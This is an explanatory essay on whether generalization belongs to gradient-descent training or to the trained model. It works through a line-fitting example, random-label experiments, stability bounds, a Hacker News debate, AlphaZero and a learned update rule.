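# Does gradient-descent training itself generalize, or only the model it produces?

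## What gradient descent does, and what generalization means

Gradient descent is the standard procedure for training neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Someone collects examples of the behaviour they want, and a computer measures how far the network's outputs are from those examples. Gradient descent then shifts the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error. The computer repeats the measurement and the shift, often millions of times. The Perceptron, a machine that Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957 to sort 20-by-20-pixel images into two classes, already corrected its weights after every mistake. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, count that rule as an instance of gradient descent.

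Generalization means good performance on cases that played no part in training. Models are trained for this purpose, since a spam filter that worked only on last year's emails would be useless. Researchers agree on this but disagree about where generalization happens. Some locate it in the finished network, some in the training that produced it, and some in the choices of the people who set up the training. They also disagree about whether a network can still learn once its weights have stopped changing. An example with one weight and three data points illustrates much of what is in dispute.

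### A line through three points

Take the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the model y = wx, a straight line through the origin with a single weight w. To score a given w, compute the model's miss at each point, square it, and average. This is the mean squared error:

E(w) = [(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)² + (3w − 6)²] / 3 = (14/3)(w − 2)²

The gradient is the slope of this error with respect to w, which works out to (28/3)(w − 2). Where the slope is negative, raising w lowers the error. So gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the slope, and that multiple is the step size. With a step size of 0.05 the rule is

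new w = w − 0.05 × (28/3)(w − 2)

At the starting point, w = 0, the slope is about −18.67, so the first step moves w to about 0.93, and the error drops from 18.67 to 5.31. The second step moves w to about 1.43 and reduces the error to 1.51. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to 2 by 8/15, so w reaches 1.996 after ten steps and tends to 2. Hardt and Recht derive the general version of this shrinking for any error that is quadratic in the weights, provided the step size is small enough. With a step size of 0.25, w overshoots 2 by more each time, going from 0 to 4.67 to −1.56 to 6.74 and onward without limit.

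With w at 2, the model's output for x = 10 is 20. No training point had x = 10.

A lookup table with three entries (1 gives 2, 2 gives 4, 3 gives 6) has a training error of exactly zero, slightly lower than the line's after any finite number of steps, but it has no entry for x = 10. The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* makes the same comparison for images in its chapter *Generalization in Classification*: a program can reach perfect training accuracy by storing every picture with its label, yet it may do no better than a random guess on a new picture.

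There are three candidates for what generalized in this example. The first is the training loop, which found w = 2 without being given that value. The second is the straight-line form, which a person chose before the loop ran and which ensures that the pattern at 1, 2 and 3 continues in proportion to 10. The third is the fitted function y = 2x, which returns 20 for an input of 10.

Changing the form shows how much it was doing. Suppose that the person had written a cubic, y = a + bx + cx² + dx³, with all four weights starting at zero. Infinitely many cubics pass through the three points, because adding any multiple of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) changes nothing at 1, 2 or 3. Gradient descent with a small enough step ends at one of them in particular, roughly

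y = 0.68 + 0.75x + 0.68x² − 0.11x³

which fits all three points exactly and gives about −37 for x = 10. The loop is the same and so are the data. The line y = 2x was available too (set b to 2 and the rest to zero), but gradient descent from zero ends at the fit whose squared weights have the smallest sum, about 1.5 here against 4 for the line. Hardt and Recht describe the general tendency: where infinitely many solutions exist, gradient descent favours ones of low complexity. In this case "low complexity" means small weights, which is not what most people would mean by a simple rule. The usual name for whatever makes a procedure prefer one rule over another when both fit the data is inductive bias.

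### Training, freezing and inference

A training run is the whole process from the first weights to the last, here w moving from 0 to about 2. The trained model is the function defined by the final weights. The designer, usually a team, is whoever chose the data, the form of the model (for a neural network, its architecture), the measure of error and the training procedure, including the starting point and step size.

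After training, developers commonly stop changing the weights and put the model to use. A model whose weights are no longer being changed is called a frozen model, and running it to get outputs is called inference. For the line, inference means multiplying x by 2. If the three points and the training loop were deleted, the answer for x = 10 would still be 20. The line also differs in this way from the lookup table, which consists only of its training data.

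Large networks are trained the same way, but computing the error over every example before each step would be slow. Practitioners therefore use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from one example or a small random batch. Because these networks have millions or billions of weights, very many settings fit the training data equally well, as with the cubic.

### The generalization gap

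Learning theorists put a number on the difference between old cases and new ones. Write R_S(f) for the average error of a model f on its training sample S, and R(f) for its expected error on a fresh case from the same source. The generalization gap is then

gap(f) = R(f) − R_S(f)

This is the definition in Hardt and Recht. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, take the absolute value of the same difference. Nobody can calculate R(f), because nobody has the complete distribution that cases come from, so people estimate it using the error on cases held back from training. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer point out that people often treat this test error as R(f) itself, which can hide noise in the test set or the effects of using one test set repeatedly.

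Test error can be a good estimate of a model's error on new cases. The model is already fixed when it is tested, so averaging its errors over the test cases is like estimating a population's mean height from a sample. Dive into Deep Learning calculates that about 10,000 test cases are enough to estimate a classifier's error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. This reasoning doesn't apply to training error, because the model was fitted to the training cases.

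A small gap is easy to mistake for success. Suppose the true rule behind the three points is y = 2x, inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4, and the lookup table returns 0 when it has no entry.

| Model | Training error | Expected error, inputs from 0 to 4 | Gap | Output for x = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line before training (w = 0) | 18.67 | 21.33 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Line after training (w = 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
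| Cubic after training | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −37 |
| Lookup table, 0 where no entry | 0 | 21.33 | 21.33 | 0 |

The untrained line and the lookup table are equally bad on new cases, since both return 0 for almost every input. But the untrained line has a far smaller gap because it is nearly as bad on the old cases. Any report of a small gap therefore needs to include the training error. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the same warning about untrained neural networks.

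Real networks can end up behaving like the lookup table. Hardt and Recht report a test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. A network with about 1.6 million weights, trained on 50,000 of these pictures, made no errors on them and labelled 86 to 89% of unseen pictures correctly, depending on the training settings. When the same procedure was run with random training labels, the training error still went to zero, but accuracy on new pictures fell to 10%, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. Gradient descent reduced the training error equally well both times, but only the original labels contained anything that could carry over to new pictures.

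### New cases of the same kind, and new kinds of case

The formula for the gap assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. When they don't, there is a distribution shift. In the example, training inputs ran only from 0 to 4, so an input of 2.5 is a new case of the same kind, while an input of 10 is a shift.

The cubic shows why the difference matters. Between 0 and 4 it is never off by more than 0.7, and its gap is close to zero, so anyone testing it on held-out cases from that range would approve it. But at 10 it is off by 57. The line and the cubic fit the three training points equally well, and they differ only slightly on held-out points from the same range.

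The right answer is 20 only because the example stipulates that y = 2x holds everywhere. If the points recorded how far a spring stretches under loads of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms, a load of 10 might bend the spring out of shape, and the line would be wrong too. The *Generalization* chapter of Dive into Deep Learning states that theory offers no guarantee without some assumption connecting the training distribution to the later one. Some models do well under a shift anyway. Explaining why requires examining what connects the two situations, which the gap does not measure.

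People call both kinds of success "generalization", and many arguments about whether networks "really" generalize happen because one person means 2.5 and another means 10.

### Learning from reward

Much of the dispute concerns systems that learn without a list of right answers. In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions, such as moves in a game or commands to a robot's motors, and receives a number, the reward, that reflects how well things went. Gradient steps then make the actions that preceded high reward more likely. One full attempt is called an episode, and training can take millions of them. Designers often run the episodes in a simulation, a software version of the real setting, because a real robot is slow and breaks when it falls. Games also allow self-play, in which the network plays against a copy of itself, often an earlier one, so the opponent improves as the network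 does. A new case here might be a maze with a layout absent from training, while switching from the simulated robot to the physical one is a distribution shift. The formula for the gap fits this setting less neatly because it assumes a fixed sample. In reinforcement learning, the situations the network encounters depend on how it currently acts, so the training data change as the weights do.

### Three questions

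People who argue about whether training generalizes are often answering different questions, and it helps to pull them apart.

Technical usage doesn't settle whether "generalization" applies to the training algorithm or to the model it produces. Hardt and Recht define the generalization gap for a predictor, meaning one finished function such as y = 2x. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) applies the word to the algorithm, which generalizes if the function it produces has a small expected error on new cases. The definitions don't really conflict, since the algorithm counts as generalizing because of the function it produces. But someone who says that gradient descent itself generalizes may mean more than this, and would then need to explain what.

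Even if everybody agrees on what "generalize" means, they can still disagree about what causes a model to generalize. According to Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, conventional wisdom credits gradient descent with large networks' ability to generalize. They contrast this with the "volume hypothesis", which holds that the networks would still generalize if their weights were drawn at random until some setting happened to fit the training data. On the straight line, random guessing would do just as well as gradient descent, because any w that fits the points closely is close to 2. On the cubic, random guesses would land on many different curves, while gradient descent from zero arrives at one. In both cases, a person also chose the form, the data and the starting point.

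The line stops learning when its weights are frozen. No input x changes w, so the answer for 10 is the same on the millionth query as on the first. Large language models are harder to classify, because a frozen one can get better at a task when the user puts a few worked examples into its input, which is called in-context learning. Whether that counts as learning depends partly on how learning is defined and partly on what happens inside the network.

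Answering any one of these questions leaves the others open. Someone can think that only the finished model generalizes, give the designer most of the credit, and still think that the model learns while in use.

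## The view that only the trained model generalizes

One view is that only the finished model generalizes, and that it is a mistake to look for generalization in the training. A pseudonymous commenter called voidspark took this view in April 2025 on Hacker News, a programmers' discussion site. Voidspark wrote that generalization is a model's ability to perform well on unseen data within its training task, and that "It's not about the training process itself." The commenter compared this to someone who studies a few multiplication tables and then works out 19 × 42 without having seen that example.

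The best argument for this view comes from how people measure generalization. *Lecture 9*, Grosse's notes on the University of Toronto's computer science site, divides the data into three parts. Researchers use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to make choices such as the size of the network, and the test set to get the final score. They are supposed to use the test set only once. If the network had trained on the test cases, nobody could tell whether it was generalizing or had memorized the answers. The weights no longer change by the time of the final test, so the score measures how well a fixed function generalizes.

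Training error can't replace a test on new inputs. In their textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville call reducing training error "simply an optimization problem" and distinguish machine learning from optimization by its further aim of low error on new inputs. The Pointer quotes the passage in *Generalization error*, a question on Stack Exchange. Low training error shows that the optimizer worked, but a lookup table of the training examples achieves it without an optimizer.

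Practitioners often plot the error on held-out cases as training proceeds. Each point comes from running the current weights on those cases, so a run of 10,000 steps with a measurement every 100 steps yields 100 scores for 100 different models. This is the reply to someone who might object that the plot shows generalization happening during training. Grosse describes how the held-out error generally falls at first and may later start to rise. Early stopping, a common trick, ends the run when the error starts to rise, which is a way of choosing one of the models. In the straight-line example from the previous section, the score after the first step belongs to the function y = 0.93x.

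The formal definition of the generalization gap also compares two error rates of the model. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines the gap for A(S), the model that a learning algorithm A returns when given a training sample S. The algorithm appears in the formula only as the source of A(S).

Some statistics describe the training procedure as a whole. Grosse imagines drawing a fresh training set, training a network on it, recording its prediction for one particular input, and repeating this many times. The average squared error then splits into three parts: the squared distance between the average prediction and the best possible one (bias), the scatter of the predictions from one training set to the next (variance), and the noise in the answers themselves. A single finished model has no such scatter, so variance has to belong to the procedure.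 Teachers also describe algorithms as generalizing. Slides from Stanford CS221, an introductory AI course, include the question "When will a learning algorithm generalize well?", and Grosse writes of both "an algorithm's generalization performance" and "a network's" on the same page. A defender of the view can accept all of this, because every number that goes into the average is still the score of some finished model.

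### Training on random labels

The best-known experimental support is the CIFAR-10 test with random labels described earlier, from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They were asking why large networks generalize, not whether the word applies to the model or to the training, but their result bears on both questions.

The researchers ran the experiment on several standard networks, with the same optimizer settings for true and random labels. Each picture kept its random label throughout the run, so a network could memorize the label. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor, though the researchers had expected it to stall or at least slow down substantially. The table gives their results without regularizers, which are additions to training meant to discourage memorizing.

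| Network | Weights (millions) | True labels: accuracy on new pictures | Random labels: accuracy on training pictures | Random labels: accuracy on new pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 1.65 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.21 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

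All four networks fit all the true training labels, and two of them fell just short of that on the random labels. The results were similar on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network fit 95.20% of the random labels there and got 0.11% of new pictures right, where guessing would give 0.1%. Trained on the true labels, it got 59.80% of new pictures right.

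Zhang and colleagues also tried the cases in between, replacing each CIFAR-10 label with a random one with some probability. The networks fit the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but their error on new pictures rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. The researchers then replaced the pictures with random noise, and the networks still reached zero training error. The networks fit noise faster than real pictures with random labels, perhaps because two noise images differ more than two photographs of cats do.

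A theorem in the same work shows that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can memorize any labelling of n examples, where d is the number of values in each input. For 50,000 pictures of 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, so the experiment was needed to show that gradient descent finds weights that fit the labels.

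"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" concludes that these networks must be easy to optimize for a different reason than the one that makes them generalize. This is very close to what a defender of the view needs. Someone who saw only the final training errors of the two Inception networks, one trained on true labels and the other on random labels, couldn't tell them apart, but could easily do so by testing both on a hundred new pictures.

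The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that training contributes nothing. It shows that the optimizer and the architecture do not guarantee generalization by themselves, since both stayed the same while the result changed. Zhang and colleagues use this point to criticize uniform stability, a measure of how much swapping one training example can change an algorithm's output. The measure doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish the two Inception networks. But generalization could still come from the procedure and the data together. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a contribution from the optimizer. For linear models they found the preference for small weights that the cubic illustrated earlier, but they said it explains only a small part of generalization. On a set of handwritten digits, an extra preprocessing step cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, even though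 the overall size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390.

### What later researchers made of the result

Training on random labels cannot teach a network to label new pictures, but the weights it learns can still help when it is later trained on new pictures. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports an experiment in which a network was trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then trained further on different pictures with either real labels or new random ones. The first stage sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it, and the paper attributes the harm to the later layers, which had become too specialized. So a network can score no better than chance on a held-out test and still have learned something useful about pictures, because the test measures its performance on only one task.

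The larger consequence was for theory, because these networks don't meet the conditions of the classical theorems, which remain true. Classical statistical learning theory limits the gap by limiting the capacity of the model class, meaning how flexibly the available functions can fit arbitrary data. If the capacity is small enough for the amount of data, training error is a reliable guide to error on new cases. The networks in the table have far too many weights for this to apply directly. Considering only the functions that gradient descent can reach doesn't help either. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if this subset were small, training on random labels would have ended with a high training error.

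They also argue that no repair along the same lines will cover every case. Suppose labels are so noisy that even the best possible model errs on 10% of new cases. A model with zero training error then has a gap of at least ten percentage points, however much data it gets, so no guarantee of a small gap can apply to it. Yet such models often do well on new cases, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call benign interpolation. They also describe double descent, which Belkin and co-workers found in 2019. As the model class grows, test error falls, rises until the class is just large enough to fit all the training data, and then falls again.

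Many of the newer explanations say that training favours simple functions among those that fit the training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this argument relies on the word "simple". They know of no theorem that connects generalization to the simplicity of an individual function; the classical theorems connect it to the simplicity of a whole class of functions. As of August 2026, they consider the explanation incomplete.

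Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, look for the explanation of generalization in the training process. Gradient descent averages the corrections from individual examples, so corrections add up only where multiple examples need the same change. They illustrate this with a linear model that has six weights, all starting at zero, and four training examples. In the "real" dataset, each example has one feature of its own plus a sixth feature shared by all four. The shared weight receives four times the correction of each private weight, so training ends with 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each of the four private ones. On a held-out fifth example, where the right answer is −1, the model outputs −0.8. In the "random" dataset, the shared feature is missing, the four private weights go to 1, and the output for the fifth example is 0.

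Those last weights would fit the "real" dataset perfectly too, but gradient descent does not reach them because of how it adds up the examples. Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that large networks work in a similar way. They measured the agreement between examples in several image networks and found very different values on real and random data. If they are right, the course of training explains why some models generalize. A defender of the view could accept this causal explanation and still insist that only the output of −0.8 for an unseen example counts as generalizing.

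### The chess engine

If generalization is a score on new cases, it matters which things can be scored. The awkward example in the Hacker News exchange was a hand-written chess engine, in which a programmer wrote the rules for choosing moves. voidspark had said that such an engine does not generalize "in ML terms", but that AlphaGo Zero does. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go through self-play, starting from only the rules.

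A commenter called fc417fc802 took voidspark's definition literally and argued that if generalizing means performing well on unseen cases, the engine qualifies. The vast majority of possible chess positions are new to it, and strictly speaking all of them are, because it was not produced by optimization. fc417fc802 called a definition "broken" if it depends on first checking whether something is a machine-learning model, and said one should treat the system as a black box and score only its inputs and outputs. The argument was a reductio against using board games as evidence. If a program can play well without generalizing, playing well doesn't show that a system generalizes. voidspark replied that the engine fails to generalize by definition, because it does not learn from data, and linked to the notes by Grosse.

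The black-box criterion is too broad. A pocket calculator returns 798 for 19 × 42 even if it has never been given that example, so by this criterion it also generalizes. So does a currency converter, or the line y = 2x when somebody types in the 2. "Generalizes" then means little more than "works on a wide range of inputs". That is worth knowing about a program, but it leaves out why the image networks were surprising when a calculator isn't. The networks were fitted to 50,000 pictures and turned out to be right about most others.

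The criterion also can't identify which cases are new without information about how the system was made. Suppose an examiner gives the same 1,000 chess positions to two closed boxes, and both choose the same good moves. One box contains an engine and the other a table of good moves for exactly those positions. Testing the boxes on new positions would expose the table, but only because its builder had no access to those positions, which is a fact about how the box was made.

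Restricting the word "generalize" to systems fitted to data creates a different problem. Take two copies of y = 2x, one that gradient descent produced (run long enough for w to round to 2) and one that a person typed in. They give the same output for every input, including 10. On voidspark's answer the first generalizes and the second does not, so the difference must lie in where the function came from. It is also hard to separate fitted systems from hand-written ones. Programmers spent decades refining chess engines by hand, and someone who raises the value of a knight after watching the engine lose is fitting it to data, though slowly.

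fc417fc802 conceded that for ordinary machine-learning systems the two usages agree, because a system that generalizes from its training will also do well as a black box. Excluding hand-written programs was possible, but "to what end?" There is a decent answer, although voidspark did not give it and replied only that generalization in machine learning is not the same as "generalness". When a system has been fitted to data, one can ask how far its success extends beyond those data. With the hand-written engine there are no training data to go beyond.

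The two were also partly arguing about different things. The thread began with AI researcher François Chollet's claim that language models cannot generalize. Another participant, daveguy, pointed out in a reply on fc417fc802's thread that Chollet was concerned with transfer to different kinds of data. For example, a network trained on Go can't translate text, however well it handles unseen Go positions.

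### What the textbook definition commits one to

Dive into Deep Learning defines the generalization error of a function f as its expected error on a new case, written R(f) earlier. The definition doesn't depend on how f was produced. Given a distribution of chess positions and a way of scoring moves, a hand-written engine has a generalization error too, and it might be lower than a trained network's. To that extent, the textbook supports fc417fc802.

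However, the same chapter estimates this error on examples withheld from the training set, and the generalization gap is this error minus the error on the training set. An engine that nobody fitted to data has no training error, so its generalization gap is undefined even though its generalization error is defined. This gives voidspark some support too.

The strongest part of this view is that the object being scored is a function, which follows from these definitions. The word "trained" is harder to justify. If generalizing means having a low generalization error, hand-written functions can do it too, and "only the trained model" is false. If it means doing well on cases the model wasn't fitted to, the claim is partly about the training set, and nobody can check it by examining the function alone. Training still isn't the thing that generalizes, just as the sun isn't the thing that is burnt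 in a sunburn, even though a mark on the skin counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it.

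## The view that training is itself a form of generalization

The opposing view is that generalization happens during training, and that a test afterwards only measures how well it went. There are at least three arguments for this view. The first is that training turns a finite set of cases into a rule. The second is that learning theory has theorems about procedures as well as about models. The third is that some procedures succeed at many different tasks. All three are summed up as "training generalizes", but they face different objections. Most of the researchers whose work bears on these arguments weren't taking sides. They wanted to know why networks generalize, or to build a program that could play several games.

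### From finite cases to a rule

In the straight-line example, training turned three pairs of numbers into a function with an output for every number. If generalizing means getting from a few cases to a rule that covers the rest, the generalizing happened during training, and inference just applies the rule.

The formal definition of a learning algorithm fits this view. In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) define it as a function that takes a finite training set and returns another function, which assigns a label to every possible input.

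Some methods don't take this step during training. The k-nearest-neighbours method, for example, only stores its training examples. Given a new case, it finds the k stored examples most similar to it and predicts from their labels, so nearly all its computation happens at inference. The argument therefore applies to gradient descent and similar methods, not to learning in general.

The main objection is that memorizing also counts as training. A lookup table that returns 0 when it has no entry satisfies Bousquet and Elisseeff's definition, because it turns a finite set of pairs into a function on all inputs. Gradient descent did much the same with randomly labelled pictures. So training can produce a function that covers new cases without doing well on them.

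Part of this disagreement is about the word "generalize". In everyday speech, it means drawing a general conclusion from particular cases, whether well or badly. Someone who meets two rude waiters in Paris and decides that all Parisians are rude has generalized. In that sense every training run generalizes, including the runs on random labels. In machine learning the word implies success, so only some runs count as generalizing.

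A better version of the argument looks at what happens within a run. In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) proposes that gradient descent finds common patterns where there are any and otherwise fits the examples one by one, an account he and Zielinski later illustrated with six weights. He compares this to building a decision tree, where an algorithm repeatedly splits the training set into groups of similar examples. If the algorithm finds no similarity, each example ends up in its own group, and the tree is much larger. The tree's size therefore shows which happened, but a network has the same number of weights either way, so Chatterjee looked at the training instead.

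His account predicts that the model learns shared patterns first. Suppose 100 examples have gradients of equal length. If the gradients all point in the same direction, the squared length of their sum is 10,000 times that of a single gradient. If they are at right angles to each other, it is 100 times. A small step reduces the error roughly in proportion to this squared length, so the error falls about 100 times faster when the gradients point in the same direction.

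To test this, Chatterjee trained a network with one hidden layer on 60,000 handwritten digits, after shuffling the labels of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of them. All five runs reached 100% training accuracy. In the runs that mixed correct and incorrect labels, the network learned the correctly labelled digits faster. With 25% or 50% of the labels shuffled, the correctly labelled digits accounted for most of the fall in error at first, and the mislabelled ones accounted for most of it once the network had fitted the others. With 75% shuffled there was no such crossover, which Chatterjee attributes to the large number of mislabelled digits. He also compared the average contribution per digit over the first ten steps, and called those results "somewhat significant but not overwhelmingly so".

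This result comes from a small network on an easy dataset, but it refines the claim that training generalizes by showing that a single run can mostly learn what the examples have in common early on and mostly memorize later. The objection still has some force. Training error falls during both stages, so Chatterjee could tell them apart only because he knew which labels he had shuffled.

### Stability, a property of the procedure

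Learning theorists attribute generalization to procedures, and algorithmic stability is the clearest case. A procedure is stable if changing one training example makes little difference to the model it returns. Bounds on the gap between training and test error usually covered every function in a class at once. Bousquet and Elisseeff wanted a bound for a particular algorithm, which they point out may never explore most of the class. For nearest neighbours, the class of functions is so flexible that theorems about capacity give no useful guarantees. Theorists in the 1970s could still prove guarantees for it because each training example affects only the predictions near it.

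The strictest version is uniform stability. Write ℓ(f, z) for the loss of a model f on a case z, meaning the size of its error there, and A(S) for the model that algorithm A returns for training set S. Then A is ε-uniformly stable if

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ ε

for every pair of training sets S and S′ that differ in one example, and for every case z. If the algorithm makes random choices, the losses are averages over those choices. Bousquet and Elisseeff's own definition deletes an example instead of replacing it, which changes ε by at most a factor of two.

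The straight line becomes more stable with more data. Replacing the point (3, 6) with (3, 9) moves the best-fitting w from 2 to about 2.64. With 1,000 copies of each of the three points, replacing one copy of (3, 6) in the same way would move w only to about 2.0006. The lookup table doesn't become more stable with more data. Replacing its entry for x = 3 with an entry for some other input drops the output for 3 from 6 to 0, whether the table has three entries or three million.

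A short argument shows that stability implies a small generalization gap. If we train a model on S and measure its loss on a fresh case, we get a test loss. If we then replace one of the examples in S with that case and retrain, the loss on the same case is a training loss. The two training sets differ in one example, so by stability the two losses differ by at most ε. Averaged over all the random draws, the first loss is the expected test error and the second is the expected training error, so the expected gap is at most ε.

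Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, worked out ε for stochastic gradient descent. Suppose that it takes T steps, using one randomly chosen example each time, and that the training examples are independent draws from the distribution that new cases come from. The theorem has four further conditions:

- The loss on each example is convex in the weights, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph.
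- The loss is β-smooth: when the weights move some distance, the gradient changes by at most β times that distance.
- The loss is L-Lipschitz, so the gradient is never longer than L.
- No step size is larger than 2/β.

Under these conditions, with n training examples and step sizes α₁ to α_T,

expected gap ≤ (2L²/n) × (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T)

If L = 1 and training takes 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the step sizes add up to 100. The expected gap in loss is then at most 200/50,000 = 0.004 with 50,000 examples and at most 0.2 with 1,000. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, meets the conditions on the loss with L = 1 if no input vector is longer than 1. Its loss is 0.69 when it gives two classes equal odds, so a guarantee of 0.2 is loose and one of 0.004 is tight. The squared error in the straight-line example doesn't meet the conditions unless w stays within a fixed range, because its slope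 otherwise grows without limit.

The proof compares two runs that start from the same weights and use the same random choices, on training sets that differ in one example. Most steps use an example that both sets contain. Because of convexity, smoothness and the limit on step size, such a step can't move the two runs' weights further apart. With probability 1/n, a step uses the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most αL, so the distance grows by at most 2αL. The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2αL/n per step. Adding up the steps and multiplying by L, which converts a distance between weights into a difference in loss, gives the bound.

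The formula includes the length of the training run but not the number of weights. Hardt and colleagues point out that some other algorithm could memorize all the data in the same number of steps without generalizing at all, so the guarantee is specific to stochastic gradient descent. It also depends on how far a different training set would have moved the result, which nobody can work out from a finished model such as y = 2x alone. The gap in the theorem is still an average over finished models, but it is small because of the training procedure.

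The bound is lowest, at zero, when training runs for no steps and returns an untrained model, such as the line at w = 0. Training for longer lowers the training error but loosens the bound, so Hardt and colleagues have to balance the two to get a guarantee about error on new cases.

### Why the bound doesn't settle the case of deep networks

The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so two runs can drift apart even on steps that use the same example. Hardt and colleagues have another theorem for this situation. It requires a loss between 0 and 1 and steps that shrink over time, with step t no larger than c/t for some constant c. The expected gap is then at most

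(1 + 1/βc)/(n − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(βc + 1)) × T^(βc/(βc + 1))

With 50,000 examples, L = 1, β = 100 and c = 0.1, this bound is about 0.08 after 10,000 steps. After 500,000 steps, or ten passes over the data, it is about 2.9, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. The step size also has to shrink, from at most 0.1 at the first step to at most 0.00001 at the ten-thousandth. Zhang and colleagues called this analysis "rather pessimistic" because it allows so few passes over the data. The worst case is even worse if the steps don't shrink. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) treats gradient descent as a continuous flow and bounds how far one changed example can move the weights. This bound grows in proportion to training time for convex losses but exponentially for non-convex ones.

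A sharper bound of the same type wouldn't help much, because uniform stability takes no account of the labels. The small Inception network had a gap of about 90 percentage points on random labels, so any such bound must be at least that large, even for a run of the same length on the true labels, where the actual gap was about 14 points. The existing bound is correct, but Hardt and Recht, two of the three people who proved it, write in their textbook that results based on uniform stability "ultimately cannot explain" how well large deep models generalize.

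*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, says that the worst-case stability condition can be too strong for large non-convex models and that much of the modern theory uses weaker or data-dependent versions. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) defines one version that averages over training sets drawn from the actual distribution and another that also averages over the test case. In principle, these can distinguish true labels from random ones, since the labels are part of the distribution. Chatterjee similarly argues that a gradient direction shared by many examples hardly changes when one of them is missing, while a direction that serves a single example may disappear with it.

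If this line of work succeeds, its guarantees will apply to gradient descent on a certain kind of data. That would support the view that a procedure can generalize, but not that gradient descent generalizes on all data.

### One procedure for three games

A training procedure can also be said to generalize if it works on different tasks. DeepMind's AlphaZero is the standard example. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) made it by removing the parts of AlphaGo Zero that suited only Go, as they describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. For instance, rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change who is winning, so AlphaGo Zero could get eight training positions out of each one. AlphaZero doesn't do this because it wouldn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward.

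AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search program uses these outputs to explore promising sequences of moves and compute better move probabilities. AlphaZero uses this search to play both sides of a game. Gradient descent then moves the network's estimate towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards those from the search. The researchers used the same architecture and almost the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. They adapted the encoding of the board and moves to each game's rules, and scaled the random noise that encourages exploration to the number of legal moves. Each training run lasted 700,000 steps.

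| Game | When AlphaZero overtook an existing program | Result of 100 games after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Stockfish, after 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Elmo, in less than 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero (trained for three days) |

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong.

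However, Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, so the shogi run would have gone the same way without the chess run. The loop in the straight-line example is general in this sense too. Given the points (1, 5), (2, 10) and (3, 15), it ends at w = 5, so it has now succeeded at two tasks without generalizing from one to the other.

A general procedure is different from a generalizing model. A procedure is general if people can run it from scratch on many tasks and get good results. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, which presents a later system called Dreamer, uses "general" in this sense for an algorithm that learns to master new domains without anyone reconfiguring it. A model generalizes if what it learned from its training cases also works on other cases, as AlphaZero's chess network does when it plays well in positions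 that weren't in its training.

The method did carry over from Go to chess, but the researchers carried it over. They had devised it for Go, found that it worked, and decided which parts to keep. When Silver and colleagues write that "we generalise this approach", they are describing what they did themselves.

### A learning rule that was itself learned

DeepMind researchers have since used gradient descent to do part of that job, as described in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the update rule, the formula that determines how an agent's experience changes its weights. In the new system, DiscoRL, a second neural network called the meta-network determines this instead. It takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for what the agent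 should do and predict. The agent's weights then change to bring its outputs closer to those targets.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first update rule is random. Many agents train at once using the same meta-network, each in its own environment. The system then estimates how well the agents perform and calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected their performance. Gradient steps on the meta-network gradually improve its update rule. After this, its weights stay fixed and it can train new agents in other environments.

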